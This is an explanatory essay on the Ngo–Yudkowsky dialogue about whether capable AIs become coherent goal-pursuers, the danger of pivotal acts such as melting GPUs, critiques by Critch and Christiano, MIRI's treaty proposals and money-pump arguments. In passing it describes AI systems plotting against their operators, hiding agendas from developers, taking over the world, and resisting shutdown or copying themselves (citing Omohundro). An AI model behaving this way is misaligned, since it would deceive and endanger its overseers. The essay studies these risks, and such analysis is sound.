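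Ngo proposed a way to estimate whether an AI would acquire unwanted abilities. For a system that designs molecular machines, we could compare the extra reward it gets from starting to model humans with the extra reward from becoming a better engineer. Yudkowsky replied that humans had acquired abilities such as nuclear engineering without being rewarded for them specifically. Ngo answered that abilities spread so widely in humans only because every generation had to learn its goals from scratch.

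A comment in the discussion of *without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* offers a mechanism for Ngo's view. Suppose gradient descent is training a network to play chess. Any computation the network uses to think about the world outside the board is unavailable for the game, so its play gets slightly worse and training removes the habit. A network that thought about the outside world well enough to subvert its own training might escape this, but training would remove the early, useless versions of that ability long before it became good enough. Even if the network had computation to spare, training would not reward such thoughts, so they could develop only by chance or as a side effect of thinking about chess.

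The same reasoning applies to mathematics that has nothing to do with the real world or with the AI itself. The comment acknowledges that scientific research is less straightforward. A biologist has to think about the world outside her equations, and often about colleagues and funders too. An AI that works with people will score better if it models people. The mechanism is therefore most reliable for closed subjects like chess, which few people were worried about.

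Ngo made a related claim about self-awareness, meaning an AI's knowledge that it is an AI and that somebody is training it. Almost every organism has some deeply built-in model of itself, which Ngo took as a sign that self-models arise only under strong pressure. He thought an AI scientist that learned from something like files of collider data would be unlikely to develop self-awareness by chance. Yudkowsky replied that we should ask not only whether the system's work required a self-model, but also how close the system was to having one. If a self-model were even slightly useful, he argued, a system that was already close could easily acquire one somewhere among its numbers without anyone noticing.

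### An agent that forgets what it is doing

Ngo's most concrete example of intelligence without coherence is an AI that has learned to carry out scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. Within that time it reasons in powerful and general ways, understanding the data and finding patterns in them. But if it runs for a week or a month, it forgets what it was doing, much as GPT-3 lost track of what it was writing in a long text. Ngo attributes this to the agent never having been trained in long-term memory, a specific skill it needs to pursue a purpose over a long period.

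This illustrates his broader view that an AI's ability to affect the world in pursuit of goals is a matter of degree and depends largely on its training data. The agent in the example isn't stupid and may never trade apples for oranges at a loss, but it can't carry out a plot that takes three months.

One of Yudkowsky's tactics for minimising the danger of using a powerful AI was to limit how far back it could attend, and to raise the limit only as far as the job required. He did not think such tactics would be enough to make the AI safe. Ngo expected that developers might not need to set a limit by hand, since an agent trained where a long attention span was useless would never develop one.

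Yudkowsky had two doubts about the limit. First, it fails if anything the agent reads, or anything in its internal state, carries information about earlier events. A scientist with severe amnesia could still run a long project if she kept good notes. Second, he doubted that a skill extends only as far as its training. He recalled that Transformer-XL, an early language model, had trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked on passages of about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold extension. Yudkowsky said that after seeing that, he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold extension either. Ngo would have been a little surprised, but assumed it would happen eventually.

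If Ngo's agent trained on experiments lasting two days, a tenfold extension would let it keep its purpose for twenty days, and a hundredfold extension for more than six months. It would then remain forgetful only if its training had been short or the skill had generalised poorly.

The example also assumes that developers will accept an agent that forgets. AI companies now compete to build systems that can keep working on longer tasks, because customers want to hand over whole projects. The example still shows that a system can reason well without being persistent, or the reverse, when training rewards only one of the two. But the main reason to treat it as a forecast was that nobody would train systems to persist, and that reason no longer holds.

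### Capable people with untidy goals

Ngo could use humans as a real example. They are the most capable agents we know of, and they are plainly not consistent maximisers of anything.

Ngo began with people who grow up without any culture, who are very bad at achieving goals. Yudkowsky didn't think we could learn much from this, because human genes assume that certain things will be present in the environment, and he saw somebody who grows up without them as a broken machine. Ngo accepted this and turned to people raised in different cultures, who differ greatly in their goals, styles of reasoning, the rules they won't break and how much they conform. He was thinking mostly of differences over time, such as those between cavemen and modern people. If all general agents had at their core a robust search for outcomes that outsiders could hardly modify, he would have expected less variation.

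Ngo had earlier suggested that it is natural for minds to follow rules. He thought obedience was as plausible a rough goal for a mind as paperclips, and that training on enough examples might make it about as strong as the human survival instinct. People override that instinct quite often, but he considered it a good starting point. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise the number of one's descendants, which people don't have even though evolution selected for descendants throughout. Ngo replied that our ancestors couldn't understand the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make it their goal. A language model does have a concept of obedience, which makes Ngo's answer stronger than it may look, but training might still instil a similar goal instead, such as pleasing whoever grades the model.

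Jaan Tallinn, a funder of AI safety research who read the exchange, suggested that people might keep their rules, even at some loss of competence, because rule-followers are easier to predict and so easier to trust. He thought that humans are right to prefer such people around them despite that loss. Some of what looks like incoherence in people may therefore be useful to them.

Yudkowsky based his reply that humans are broken things on a point about evolution. If a species that worked even worse than humans could build computers, he said, that species would be having this conversation instead. Evolution produced humans, who are just barely able to build computers and have many oddities unique to them. Anyone who hopes to see the same oddities in an AI will probably be disappointed, even if they try to train them in.

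His example of a brilliant person in whom the oddities had begun to fade was von Neumann, who co-authored the utility theorem and knew a good deal about himself. Von Neumann did not confine his intelligence to science and ignore politics or the question of whether he had a utility function.

Von Neumann is a single case, and Yudkowsky chose him. Two days later, Yudkowsky commented on a summary in which Ngo had written that awareness of utility functions makes people more consequentialist. He said that in almost all cases this awareness has only a very slight effect on how effective people are, because humans are poor at reflecting on themselves. If he is right, von Neumann can't have owed much of his success to his theory. Von Neumann's breadth is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than his mathematics is. It suggests that great ability in one field tends to come with ability in others,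 but someone with broad ability can still want inconsistent things.

Ngo replied that the AIs in question would be only slightly above human level, and so presumably only slightly less broken than humans. He retracted his first message saying this but made a similar point in his summary on 10 September. He added that such systems needn't depart from the consequentialist ideal in the same ways humans do, and that developers could push them towards useful departures.

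This is a good reply to the claim that a perfect mind would be coherent, since nobody expects the first AI above human level to be perfect. It relies on a period in which AIs are better than us but not vastly better. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between AI of roughly human ability and AI that would destroy the world if somebody ran it on more chips and let it search further, as one can with the game-playing program MuZero. Even a short period might be long enough for Ngo's purposes, depending on what people do in that time.

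### Values that depend on the situation

Ngo observed that humans deviate from the ideal of coherence but gave no general theory of why trained minds would. A later critic of the coherence claim proposed one but called it low-confidence speculation. The critic argued against strong coherence, which means always choosing whatever maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world.

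On this account, no natural or artificial process that produces sophisticated minds gives them such a function. Evolution and gradient descent keep whatever computations did well in the past. The critic drew on shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed to explain how learning creates values. A shard is an influence on decisions that is learned from past rewards and is strongest in situations like those in which the rewards came.

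Suppose a man has two such influences, generosity and thrift, and can either give a friend £10 or keep £15 for himself. The gift scores 10 on generosity and 0 on thrift, while keeping the money scores 0 on generosity and 15 on thrift. At dinner with friends, generosity has a weight of 0.7 and thrift 0.3, so the gift scores 0.7 × 10 = 7, keeping the money scores 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, and he makes the gift. In a business negotiation the weights are reversed, so the gift scores 3, keeping the money scores 10.5, and he keeps the money. No single pair of numbers for the two outcomes fits both choices, unless we count "a gift at dinner" and "a gift in a negotiation" as different outcomes.

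The critic's evidence comes from mammals. Fear, play, friendship and love all helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, yet animals seem to care about these things for their own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares cite much the same facts to show that minds don't end up wanting what their training selected for. The two readings are compatible, but the two sides still disagree about whether a mind's separate values stay separate as it becomes more capable.

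One critic argued that a mind with many values would keep them, because it has no reason to replace them with a single one. Most of us would refuse a pill that turned us into maximisers of some simple utility function, since it would destroy most of what we care about. An AI whose values depended on the situation would refuse to rewrite itself into one for the same reason.

One commenter replied that coherence could spread without any pill. If some parts of a mind cooperate and the others get in each other's way, the cooperating parts will get results more often and may gradually win over the rest. The critic answered that the parts form no stable alliance, because each part's influence changes with the situation. But the critic also admitted that they would take pills to remove particular desires that interfered with more important aims. The commenter then asked where a long series of such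 pills would lead. Each would remove one conflict, and nobody would have to choose coherence as such.

Another commenter observed that a mind can build something more coherent than itself without changing itself, as humans may now be doing. The critic replied that nobody knows how to design a capable mind directly, only how to train one, and that training produces more bundles. The commenter proposed putting any capable mind inside a loop that asks it for plans, scores each plan against a fixed goal and carries out the best. This might be inefficient and a terrible idea, but it doesn't require anyone to design a mind from scratch.

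The refusal to take the pill is a good reason to doubt that capable minds will suddenly adopt a simple utility function. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that they could gradually become more coherent, or that an incoherent mind could be part of a coherent system.

### What people do to become capable, and to become coherent

Another sceptic compared how people try to become more capable with how they try to become more coherent. People who want more ability to act in the world earn money, befriend the powerful or study something relevant. People who want to become coherent go on long walks to think about what they have really wanted over the years, try very different ways of living or take psychedelic mushrooms. The two sets of activities hardly overlap, and some conflict. The sceptic offered this as a suggestive analogy, not a proof.

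The sceptic argues that capability consists mostly of knowledge of the world, whereas coherence, as the sceptic defines it, requires knowing and changing oneself. A mind with limited computing power has to divide its effort between the two. A person can spend their whole life seeking complete inner harmony and achieve nothing else. The sceptic also argues that children and language models learn an enormous amount from others before they can reflect on any of it. By the time they can, they have already formed a tangle of habits that neither they nor anyone else can inspect.

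Much of this dispute depends on what coherence means. The sceptic meant having no conflicting drives and acting for the same purposes at all times. One respondent used a weaker definition, which only rules out taking an action that gets you less of everything you want than another available action would. Those wants can be numerous and vague, and can include enough leisure to avoid burning out. By this definition, successful people are fairly coherent most of the time, and taking mushrooms probably does not make people more coherent.

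The modest definition is closer to what Yudkowsky illustrated with his fruit trades, and it weakens the supposed trade-off. Another respondent knew that if he took his phone to bed he would still be looking at it at midnight, which seemed stupid to him in the daytime. He started leaving the phone outside the bedroom, which removed a conflict between his daytime and midnight preferences without any soul-searching.

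The same respondent said he was extremely coherent while playing chess or multiplying two ten-digit numbers, and asked why a similar structure couldn't govern the rest of his behaviour. The sceptic agreed that it could. But nobody had explained why we should expect training to produce this result without aiming at it.

### Tasks that demand coherence

The most effective reply was that a mind doesn't have to be coherent unless it is to complete a complicated task. Such a task takes many actions, perhaps in several fields and over a long time, and all of them have to serve the task. A process that keeps changing its aim won't finish. So the more actions a task requires and the longer they take, the more closely anything that completes it will resemble an agent with the task as its goal.

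The sceptic largely agreed, and had partly anticipated the point, but distinguished the claim that any process able to reach a difficult end must be coherent over time from the claim that the minds taking part in it will themselves become coherent. A shipyard can spend three years building a ship even though its welders and accountants have quite different aims and half of them leave before the launch. Similarly, a single run of a language model on one job might be coherent even though the underlying network has no settled aims that carry over to the next job.

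This concession is significant because a single coherent run can do a lot of harm if the job is harmful or the instructions are careless. But a network without lasting aims of its own would have nothing to pursue across thousands of unrelated runs, which removes one reason for fear. Those who worry about hidden, persistent goals in the network would need a further argument.

The respondent who made the point about tasks argued that any highly capable mind that can modify itself should end up coherent. The parts of the mind that care about the distant future will plan for it, and over time they should bring the parts that care only about the moment under control and strike bargains among themselves. The sceptic replied that training data and the environment usually shape a mind much more than its own plans do. They may reward quick results and strengthen the short-sighted parts, which may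 also join forces against the planners. The sceptic added that people may distrust anyone who pursues a distant goal without firm rules to restrain them.

Other participants thought it hardly mattered whether coherence emerges on its own, because developers are deliberately building systems that stick to their goals, since an AI that needs new instructions at every step isn't worth much. A researcher who studies how models keep secrets agreed that a valuable superintelligence would have to pursue a goal for a long time, even when others tried to trick it into emptying its bank account, for example. He did not think it would also need to be consistent enough to hide an agenda from people with full control over it. He expected that if developers trained a model to deny knowing a fact, the fact would still be fairly easy to extract, and he saw no reason why smarter models should be much better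 at hiding it.

This corrects both sides of the dispute. Commercial pressure rewards persistence at a job, but it may do little to produce the consistency an AI would need to deceive its makers for years.

### How far the human example reaches

Humans show that general intelligence doesn't require perfect coherence. They have reached the Moon even though their goals conflict, their principles vary with their upbringing, and their choices depend on circumstances such as whether they are at dinner. This refutes the claim that intelligence requires a complete and consistent set of preferences. Yudkowsky doesn't make that claim, and his remark about computers implies that we should expect the first species to build them to be barely capable of doing so.

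It leaves open what happens well above human level. *The Problem* notes that humans are a young species and that evolution has only begun to explore the possible kinds of general intelligence. Some limits on human intelligence were accidents of anatomy. The birth canal can't widen much without making it harder to walk, which limited brain size, whereas AI developers can sometimes add ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Human minds are therefore a poor sample of what is possible, which is a reason for caution about predicting either that AIs will share our inconsistencies or that they will lose them.

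*An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* gives a reason to think that highly capable minds would lose their inconsistencies. Such a mind keeps gaining knowledge, which involves deep changes to the mind itself. If strong goal pursuit acts on every part of it, no feature will last unless it has to. People keep their quirks partly because they can't rewrite their brains. An AI that could rewrite itself might discard any inconsistency that got in its way, including one its makers relied on for safety.

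But this assumes that the mind already pursues many goals strongly, and Ngo argues that a mind might learn a great deal without doing so. Some researchers even expect AI systems to become less coherent, or more of a "hot mess", as they get smarter. Ngo's argument also requires an AI's departures from the ideal to last only until systems slightly better than humans have done whatever people need them to do.

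## Why the dispute matters for pivotal acts

How long an AI's incoherence needs to last as it becomes more capable depends on what people want it to do. If stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI requires only slightly more than human ability, the erratic early systems that Ngo expects might do it before more dangerous ones arrive. Yudkowsky thinks it requires far more. If he is right about that and about coherence, an AI built for this task is likely to kill the people it was meant to protect.

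### From coherence to pivotal acts

Neither man set out the connection step by step, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A pivotal act requires an AI whose abilities are well above human ones.
2. By default, an AI with such abilities will be broadly coherent. Its choices will fit together over outcomes in the world at large, and not only within its task.
3. A broadly coherent AI is lethal if its makers have specified its goals imperfectly.
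4. So no pivotal act is safe unless people first get much better at alignment.

The conclusion also depends on people being currently unable to specify an AI's goals well enough. Ngo did not contest this in his dialogue with Yudkowsky. He opened by agreeing that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs seems very difficult, and hoped that humans would not have to face the full problem because at some point AIs would be doing most of the work.

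His main objection is to the claim that such ability brings coherence by default. Even if minds above a certain level do pursue goals in the world, he thought that level was probably well above the human one, and that AIs in between could help solve the alignment problem. He also doubted, less firmly, that every pivotal act needs an AI far above human level. He said people can fill in the gaps for a less general AI, which might let it achieve quite a lot more.

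Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act requires an AI much smarter than a human. If a mind barely smarter than a human could do the job, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do it directly. The only exception he could think of was building a friendly AI, but handing that job to an AI would be circular, since an AI that people could trust with it would already be aligned.

Ngo also asked how far an AI's aims have to stray before it kills anyone. He suggested that training might lead an AI to spend 99% of its time on an engineering problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI is lethal if it designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its time (about seven hours in a month of continuous thinking) on how to kill its operators. To avoid this, the fraction would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought.

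Yudkowsky said in 2022 that he would accept an AGI with imperfect goals if it carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks present methods fall far short of even this standard, partly because the operators can't practise the task. If the task were melting the world's GPUs, for example, they couldn't fail a thousand times first, because other people would notice.

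During a break in the first session, Soares proposed a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change somebody's mind about the larger dispute. He asked whether systems able to perform a pivotal act would use their outputs to optimise the future unless somebody put significant technical work into aligning them. His question is better for not mentioning coherence. A system could choose among molecular designs with perfect consistency and care about nothing else, and an inconsistent system could still push the world hard in some direction. Evidence about consistency therefore bears on pivotal acts only if it also shows what the system is trying to affect.

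Ngo accepted the crux for one pivotal act, doing better alignment research, and perhaps for some others, but not for all or necessarily most pivotal acts. This concession is awkward for him because alignment research was the act he had proposed.

A week later Soares guessed where he and Ngo disagreed. He thought Ngo found it plausible that plans able to force history into a narrow range work like lasers, but took this as a reason to save the world without such plans. In Soares's view, Ngo saw the successes of AlphaFold and GPT as evidence that shallower systems might be enough. Soares expected a sharp change once AIs could plan more deeply. He put almost none of his own effort into aligning the shallow systems because he thought they would neither kill people nor save them.

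### Four candidate tasks

Yudkowsky answered most proposals for a weaker AI by asking what people would do with it. He argued that an AI could be as safe as a rock and still be too weak to save the world.

Yudkowsky's own example is melting all GPUs with nanosystems, molecular-scale machines that would copy themselves, operate in the open air and destroy only the chips. He doesn't think this is the easiest pivotal act to align, since the machines would have to cope with all the complications of the outside world. He uses it because it needs about the right amount of power and is about as politically unacceptable as the real options. In 2022 he called it a mild overestimate of the power required. He had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he didn't name it, so nobody else can check the estimate against it.

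The two men discussed three other tasks besides this one. Their views on all four were as follows.

| Task | What it takes | Yudkowsky's view | Ngo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing a machine-checked proof | A long search through formal steps, with no need to model the physical world | Plausibly much easier to build without agency. He knew of no way to save the world with a proof, and would have switched to this research at once if there were one. | An AI could go far beyond humans without having goals about the world. He used the task as a clear test case, not as a way to stop other projects. |
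| Analysing data that someone else collected | Hypotheses about the real world, but no experiments to plan | More dangerous than mathematics, maybe less than active science. Training might still produce an active scientist by accident. No pivotal act uses only this ability. | An AI could solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness. He counted alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem. |
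| Designing nanosystems that melt all GPUs | Engineering well above human level, for machines that must work in the open world | Lethally dangerous, but less so than alignment research. Powerful enough to stop other projects. | Training might keep nearly all of the AI's attention on the engineering. He was unsure how the geopolitics of a pivotal act would work. |
| Doing alignment research | For Yudkowsky, writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail; for Ngo, solving scientific problems without much agency | Extremely dangerous. Anyone who could do it safely should perform some other act first, which would need less alignment. | AIs will probably be strongly superhuman at this before they are strongly superhuman at seeking power. |

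Yudkowsky thinks that every useful task for an AI is dangerous. Ngo hopes that alignment research will be an exception, and described it as solving an intellectual problem rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, however its programmers describe the problem. He worries about a powerful mind thinking about a subject in which dangerous strategies are easy to find. He expects the first alignment method that works in practice to be 98% keeping the AI away from such subjects and 2% getting it to think about one of them without coming up with a strategy that kills everyone.

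He would want to keep an AI away from AI code and human psychology. But "alignment research" covers everything from checking an experiment to inventing a new theory of minds, and the danger he describes comes mainly from the more ambitious work. Ngo's proposal has a different weakness, because research alone does not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Once an AI had found a solution, every developer would have to adopt it, or somebody would have to use it to build a system that held the others back.

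Ngo tried to weaken the link between usefulness and danger by treating an AI's influence on the world as a matter of degree, arguing that good science requires much less influence than running a company. Yudkowsky answered that the amount of influence matters less than the abilities needed to have any at all. By his analogy, making a single mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would not have been much easier than making a hundred million.

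The point holds for vaccines, because a society needs most of modern biology before it can make the first one. Whether the same is true of engineering depends on how much of the required thinking people have already reduced to narrower problems. Ngo asked what separates designing a nanosystem from predicting how a protein folds, and Yudkowsky agreed that this could be a crux. He said that if the two tasks posed the same kind of problem, people might be able to design a nanosystem safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2. He didn't believe they did, but his only argument was that anyone who could explain specifically why nobody had yet built such an AI would know what extra thinking it needs.

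### From chess to the galaxy

In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo used a list of tasks to ask where danger begins, and why it begins there. The tasks were beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. He thought an AI could probably write the poem and solve the Riemann hypothesis, as well as win at chess, without becoming a dangerous agent.

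Ngo found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's line seems to run between ordinary people and Einstein, since there is no obvious reason for such an important boundary to fall within the human range. Humans need a lot of agency to look for a cure for cancer, but they are also badly adapted to abstract thinking, which is why programs beat them so easily at chess. He asked why a system less agentic than humans couldn't also beat them at curing cancer.

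Some readers tried to draw the boundary by type of task. One pointed out that programmers can describe every legal chess move, so a chess program cannot look for another way to win. Another thought that an AI might found a billion-dollar company just by trading shares very well. But if it had to sell a real product against established competitors, it would have to outwit them, and it would then be close to noticing that it could outwit people in general.

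These suggestions are more useful than an appeal to difficulty because they identify what an AI would have to learn. They also imply that two equally hard pivotal acts could differ greatly in danger. Solving a design problem with a checkable answer would be much closer to chess than defeating opponents who fight back. Yudkowsky's objection to the safer kind is that a pivotal act has to stop people who don't want to be stopped.

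Ngo restated his hope in terms of comparative advantage. He hoped that an AI capable of groundbreaking science would be much better at science than at taking over the world, though he didn't expect it to be narrow by current standards. Humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped their intelligence for tasks more like building civilisations. An AI that learned mainly from science might become capable of such research before it became capable of taking over the world.

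He conceded that this would eventually stop helping, because a sufficiently capable AI could take over easily even if takeover were its weakest skill. The question for him was whether the first AI able to perform a pivotal act would arrive before then. His own list isn't encouraging, since it puts solving the alignment problem after taking over the USA. If the tasks are in order of difficulty, an AI capable of the act he favours could also do a great deal of harm. In a later reply he left open whether alignment is harder than killing everyone. Another reader thought killing everyone should be comparatively easy, because humans can live only within narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and diet.

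Ngo's case for alignment research depends on the difference between an AI being able to do harm and being disposed to do it. He can't rely on the AI being too weak to take over, so he has to show that learning to do the research would leave it with little tendency to try.

### Disagreements about politics and timing

Coherence may not be the central issue between the two men. Yudkowsky asked readers not to single out a main argument, and he said he hadn't talked much about consequentialism until people began to dispute it. Soares thought Yudkowsky regarded his points about consequentialism more as obvious background facts.

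Ngo also influenced the choice of subject. He said he was better placed to discuss how minds work than how governments behave, and that public claims about geopolitics were more sensitive. But he suggested two pivotal acts that depend mainly on politics.

One plan was to monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work together on a single project without either worrying that the other was secretly racing ahead. Yudkowsky thought that countries do not behave that way in real history, and that weaker monitoring, if they agreed to it, would not prevent disaster once the knowledge had spread. He also saw little for the AI to do in this plan and asked why people couldn't carry it out already, though he warned readers that trying would backfire.

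Ngo's other proposal was to use AI to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would frighten the most important decision-makers into slowing development. Yudkowsky equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered almost the worst ability to try to align. This seems too quick, because a government can check a proof or repeat a demonstration, and officials could be right to change their minds if an AI merely made the danger visible. Yudkowsky would have a stronger case if officials had to rely only on the AI's eloquence.

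They also disagreed about how much time there would be. Yudkowsky expected AI to stay near human level for less than five years. He gave more than even odds to scenarios in which companies could build a prototype self-driving car, but AI became lethal before regulators allowed such cars on the mass market. Ngo expected people to use near-human AI to create great wealth and make useful scientific advances. He also expected them to collect a very large amount of data that rewards AIs for following instructions, and to take the prospect of AGI much more seriously. The longer AI stays near human level, the more chances there are to solve the problem without a single decisive act.

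Agreeing about coherence would not settle the dispute about pivotal acts. Someone who accepts everything Yudkowsky believes about minds could still think that governments will monitor AI projects well enough to keep them from building dangerous AIs, and someone who accepts Ngo's view could still fear that nothing a safe, unagentic AI can do will stop reckless developers. The question of coherence matters most to people who expect to soon need an AI far above human level.

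### Critics of the single decisive act

By 2022 Yudkowsky was making the point about usefulness and danger more bluntly, claiming that there are no weak pivotal acts. A weak pivotal act would use an AI too weak to be dangerous to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. He argued that the people who don't want to be stopped are about as capable as those who want to stop them. If humans can't already stop them, they need a system that can work out how, and such a system would not be weak enough to be safe. He mocked the idea of releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to provide scientifically literate arguments about everything, writing that it would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory.

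The argument is persuasive if people fail to stop one another because they aren't clever enough, but they may instead have too few competent workers. A million AI inspectors, each no better than a good human one, might read code or examine records on a scale that no government could afford with human staff, without having to invent anything that people couldn't understand. A state could still refuse to admit them, but the choice between what humans can do now and what only a superintelligence can do leaves out the possibility of using many ordinary AI workers.

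The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees that no weak pivotal act exists. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), however, he argues that although humanity still needs to change course, it should not rely on one person, institution or AI to make the whole change. He argues that a laboratory that intends to burn everyone's GPUs will frighten its rivals into trying to act first. It will also need staff who are willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether an employee might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

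Critch's example of a better approach is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that appear to be running rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each built and installed parts of it, he would call it a pivotal process. He thinks the process would be safer, because the change would come piece by piece, and more practical, because nobody would seem to be seizing control. He doesn't claim that it would succeed, and he sets aside whether this particular system would be enough.

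Yudkowsky asked in a comment what kind of world dictatorship would run the devices and monitor every computer, and what violence Critch expected against countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and he thought Critch's plan sounded gentler only because it was vague. Another reader observed that a pulse weapon is not very different from a missile, so a false alarm might mean firing one into another country.

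They are right about the example, but Critch's point about incentives still holds. A company that announces a plan to disable its competitors gives them a reason to hurry, however good its intentions. It is less clear that dividing the work among institutions makes the AI safer. If securing the internet requires a superhuman AI engineer, the participating institutions still have to trust that AI. Critch's approach avoids the argument from coherence only if the separate jobs are easy enough for people or weaker AIs to do.

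Paul Christiano goes further and doubts that an aligned AI has to perform a pivotal act at all. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that the world might well respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the risk. But he expects AI to become useful for alignment and other work before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He expects AIs to help in a small way by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before AI can double the pace of AI research.

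Christiano thus denies that the world has to wait for one very powerful system. If he is right, each generation of AI can help make the next one safer. Yudkowsky could accept that early systems will help a little but deny that they will help enough before a careless developer overtakes them. The disagreement would then be about how quickly capabilities grow and how well alignment work can keep up.

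Other critics object to the term "pivotal act" itself. One argued that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. A defender of the term replied that this is too general to be much use, because AGI is a new kind of event that will destroy the world by default if nobody takes deliberate action. The critic answered that a heroic team might save a failing nuclear reactor, but most of a power station's safety comes from many layers of protection that stop small faults from spreading. Such layers are a poor substitute for a decisive act if one unregulated laboratory can get past them all, but they would help a great deal if dangerous systems fail in small ways first.

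### From pivotal acts to an international halt

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers would only delay disaster unless progress in both computer hardware and software came to a severe halt worldwide. He seemed to consider such a halt out of reach at the time, but MIRI now campaigns for something close to it.

MIRI changed its strategy in 2024, saying in an update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The *Summary* of its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four possible futures. In one, the United States races to build superintelligence and control AI development around the world, which would amount to a pivotal act by a government. In another, countries build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI, which they can later use to halt frontier development. The other two are light regulation and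 a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects.

MIRI supports a halt. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), MIRI researcher Aaron Scher proposed a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict research. He drew on past arms-control agreements, but acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a longer example of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would mainly limit the scale of training and restrict certain research. MIRI has since published an article in the political newspaper *The Hill* asking the US government to lead coordination of a global halt, according to its *Announcing: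 AI StopWatch* (2026).

This is much closer to Ngo's monitoring proposal than Yudkowsky's 2021 reply would have suggested. But Ngo wanted monitoring to make a joint American and Chinese project possible, whereas MIRI wants it to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely. A strict treaty would answer Yudkowsky's complaint that weak monitoring doesn't work. His other complaint, that governments won't agree to strict monitoring, still applies, and MIRI is campaigning to change their minds.

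MIRI can hold the new position and keep its view of capable minds. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty warns that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere, builds a superhuman AI with present methods. That includes a laboratory hoping to save the world with one. If nobody can build a safe AI for that purpose in time, it makes sense to reconsider what humans can do themselves, including options that once seemed politically impossible.

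If Ngo's view of minds is right, a halt would have a greater downside, because a strict limit on training would also prevent people from building the systems he hoped for. These would be better than humans at alignment research but not yet very agentic. Anyone who thinks such systems are likely would want the limit set high enough to allow them, if they could tell how high that was.

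## Do money-pump arguments show that capable agents must maximise utility?

Ngo's hope of using systems slightly better than humans would be much weaker if becoming more capable forced an AI to become coherent. The best-known argument that it would is the money pump. A capable agent presumably won't let anyone take its money through a series of trades. If it can be sure of preventing this only by choosing as an expected utility maximiser would, then capable agents will choose that way.

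### Three dollars for the same cup of coffee

The coffee drinker described earlier prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. Suppose she has a cup with one lump and will pay a dollar to swap her cup for one she prefers. A seller offers her three lumps, then two, then one, and she pays a dollar for each swap. She now has one lump again and three dollars less, and the seller can start again.

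The coffee drinker can escape the money pump by thinking ahead. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson points out that an agent who knows all the offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one. The coffee drinker knows that if she had the two-lump cup, she would pay to go back to one lump. Buying the two-lump cup would therefore leave her with her original cup and three dollars less, which she likes less than stopping at three lumps. So she buys the three-lump cup and stops. She has not been exploited, because she spent a dollar on something she prefers to what she had.

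Gustafsson repairs the pump by moving the payment to the beginning. The seller announces three offers, and the dealing ends as soon as she accepts one. First, he will go away if she pays him a dollar. If she refuses, he will swap her one-lump cup for a two-lump cup for free. If she refuses that too, he will swap it for a three-lump cup, also for free. She reasons backwards again. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers three lumps to one. Refusing the second offer would therefore get her three lumps, and she prefers two, so she would accept it. Refusing to pay would thus leave her with two lumps. She would rather have one lump and a dollar less, so she pays, although she could have kept her cup for nothing by refusing all three offers. With a long enough series of offers, the seller can take more than a million dollars, provided that her preferences don't change as she gets poorer.

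She could still protect herself by sticking to a plan to refuse all three offers. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to turn down the three-lump cup at the end, even though she prefers it to the one in her hand. This objection is fair for an ideally rational person, but developers might build an AI that sticks to its plans in this way. The pump therefore works only against agents that decide afresh at each step.

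### From lost dollars to machines

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) applied this kind of reasoning to computers in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*. He argued that systems able to improve themselves will converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. Such a system has a reason to remove its vulnerabilities, meaning anything in its preferences that makes it lose resources without benefit. He held that a system without vulnerabilities must have preferences that fit a utility function, and he expected it to show drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. Omohundro (2008) warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines unless its makers designed it very carefully.

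These losses can occur even when no one is trying to exploit the agent. *Coherence theorems*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. This person will waste a lot of money on taxis between the three cities.

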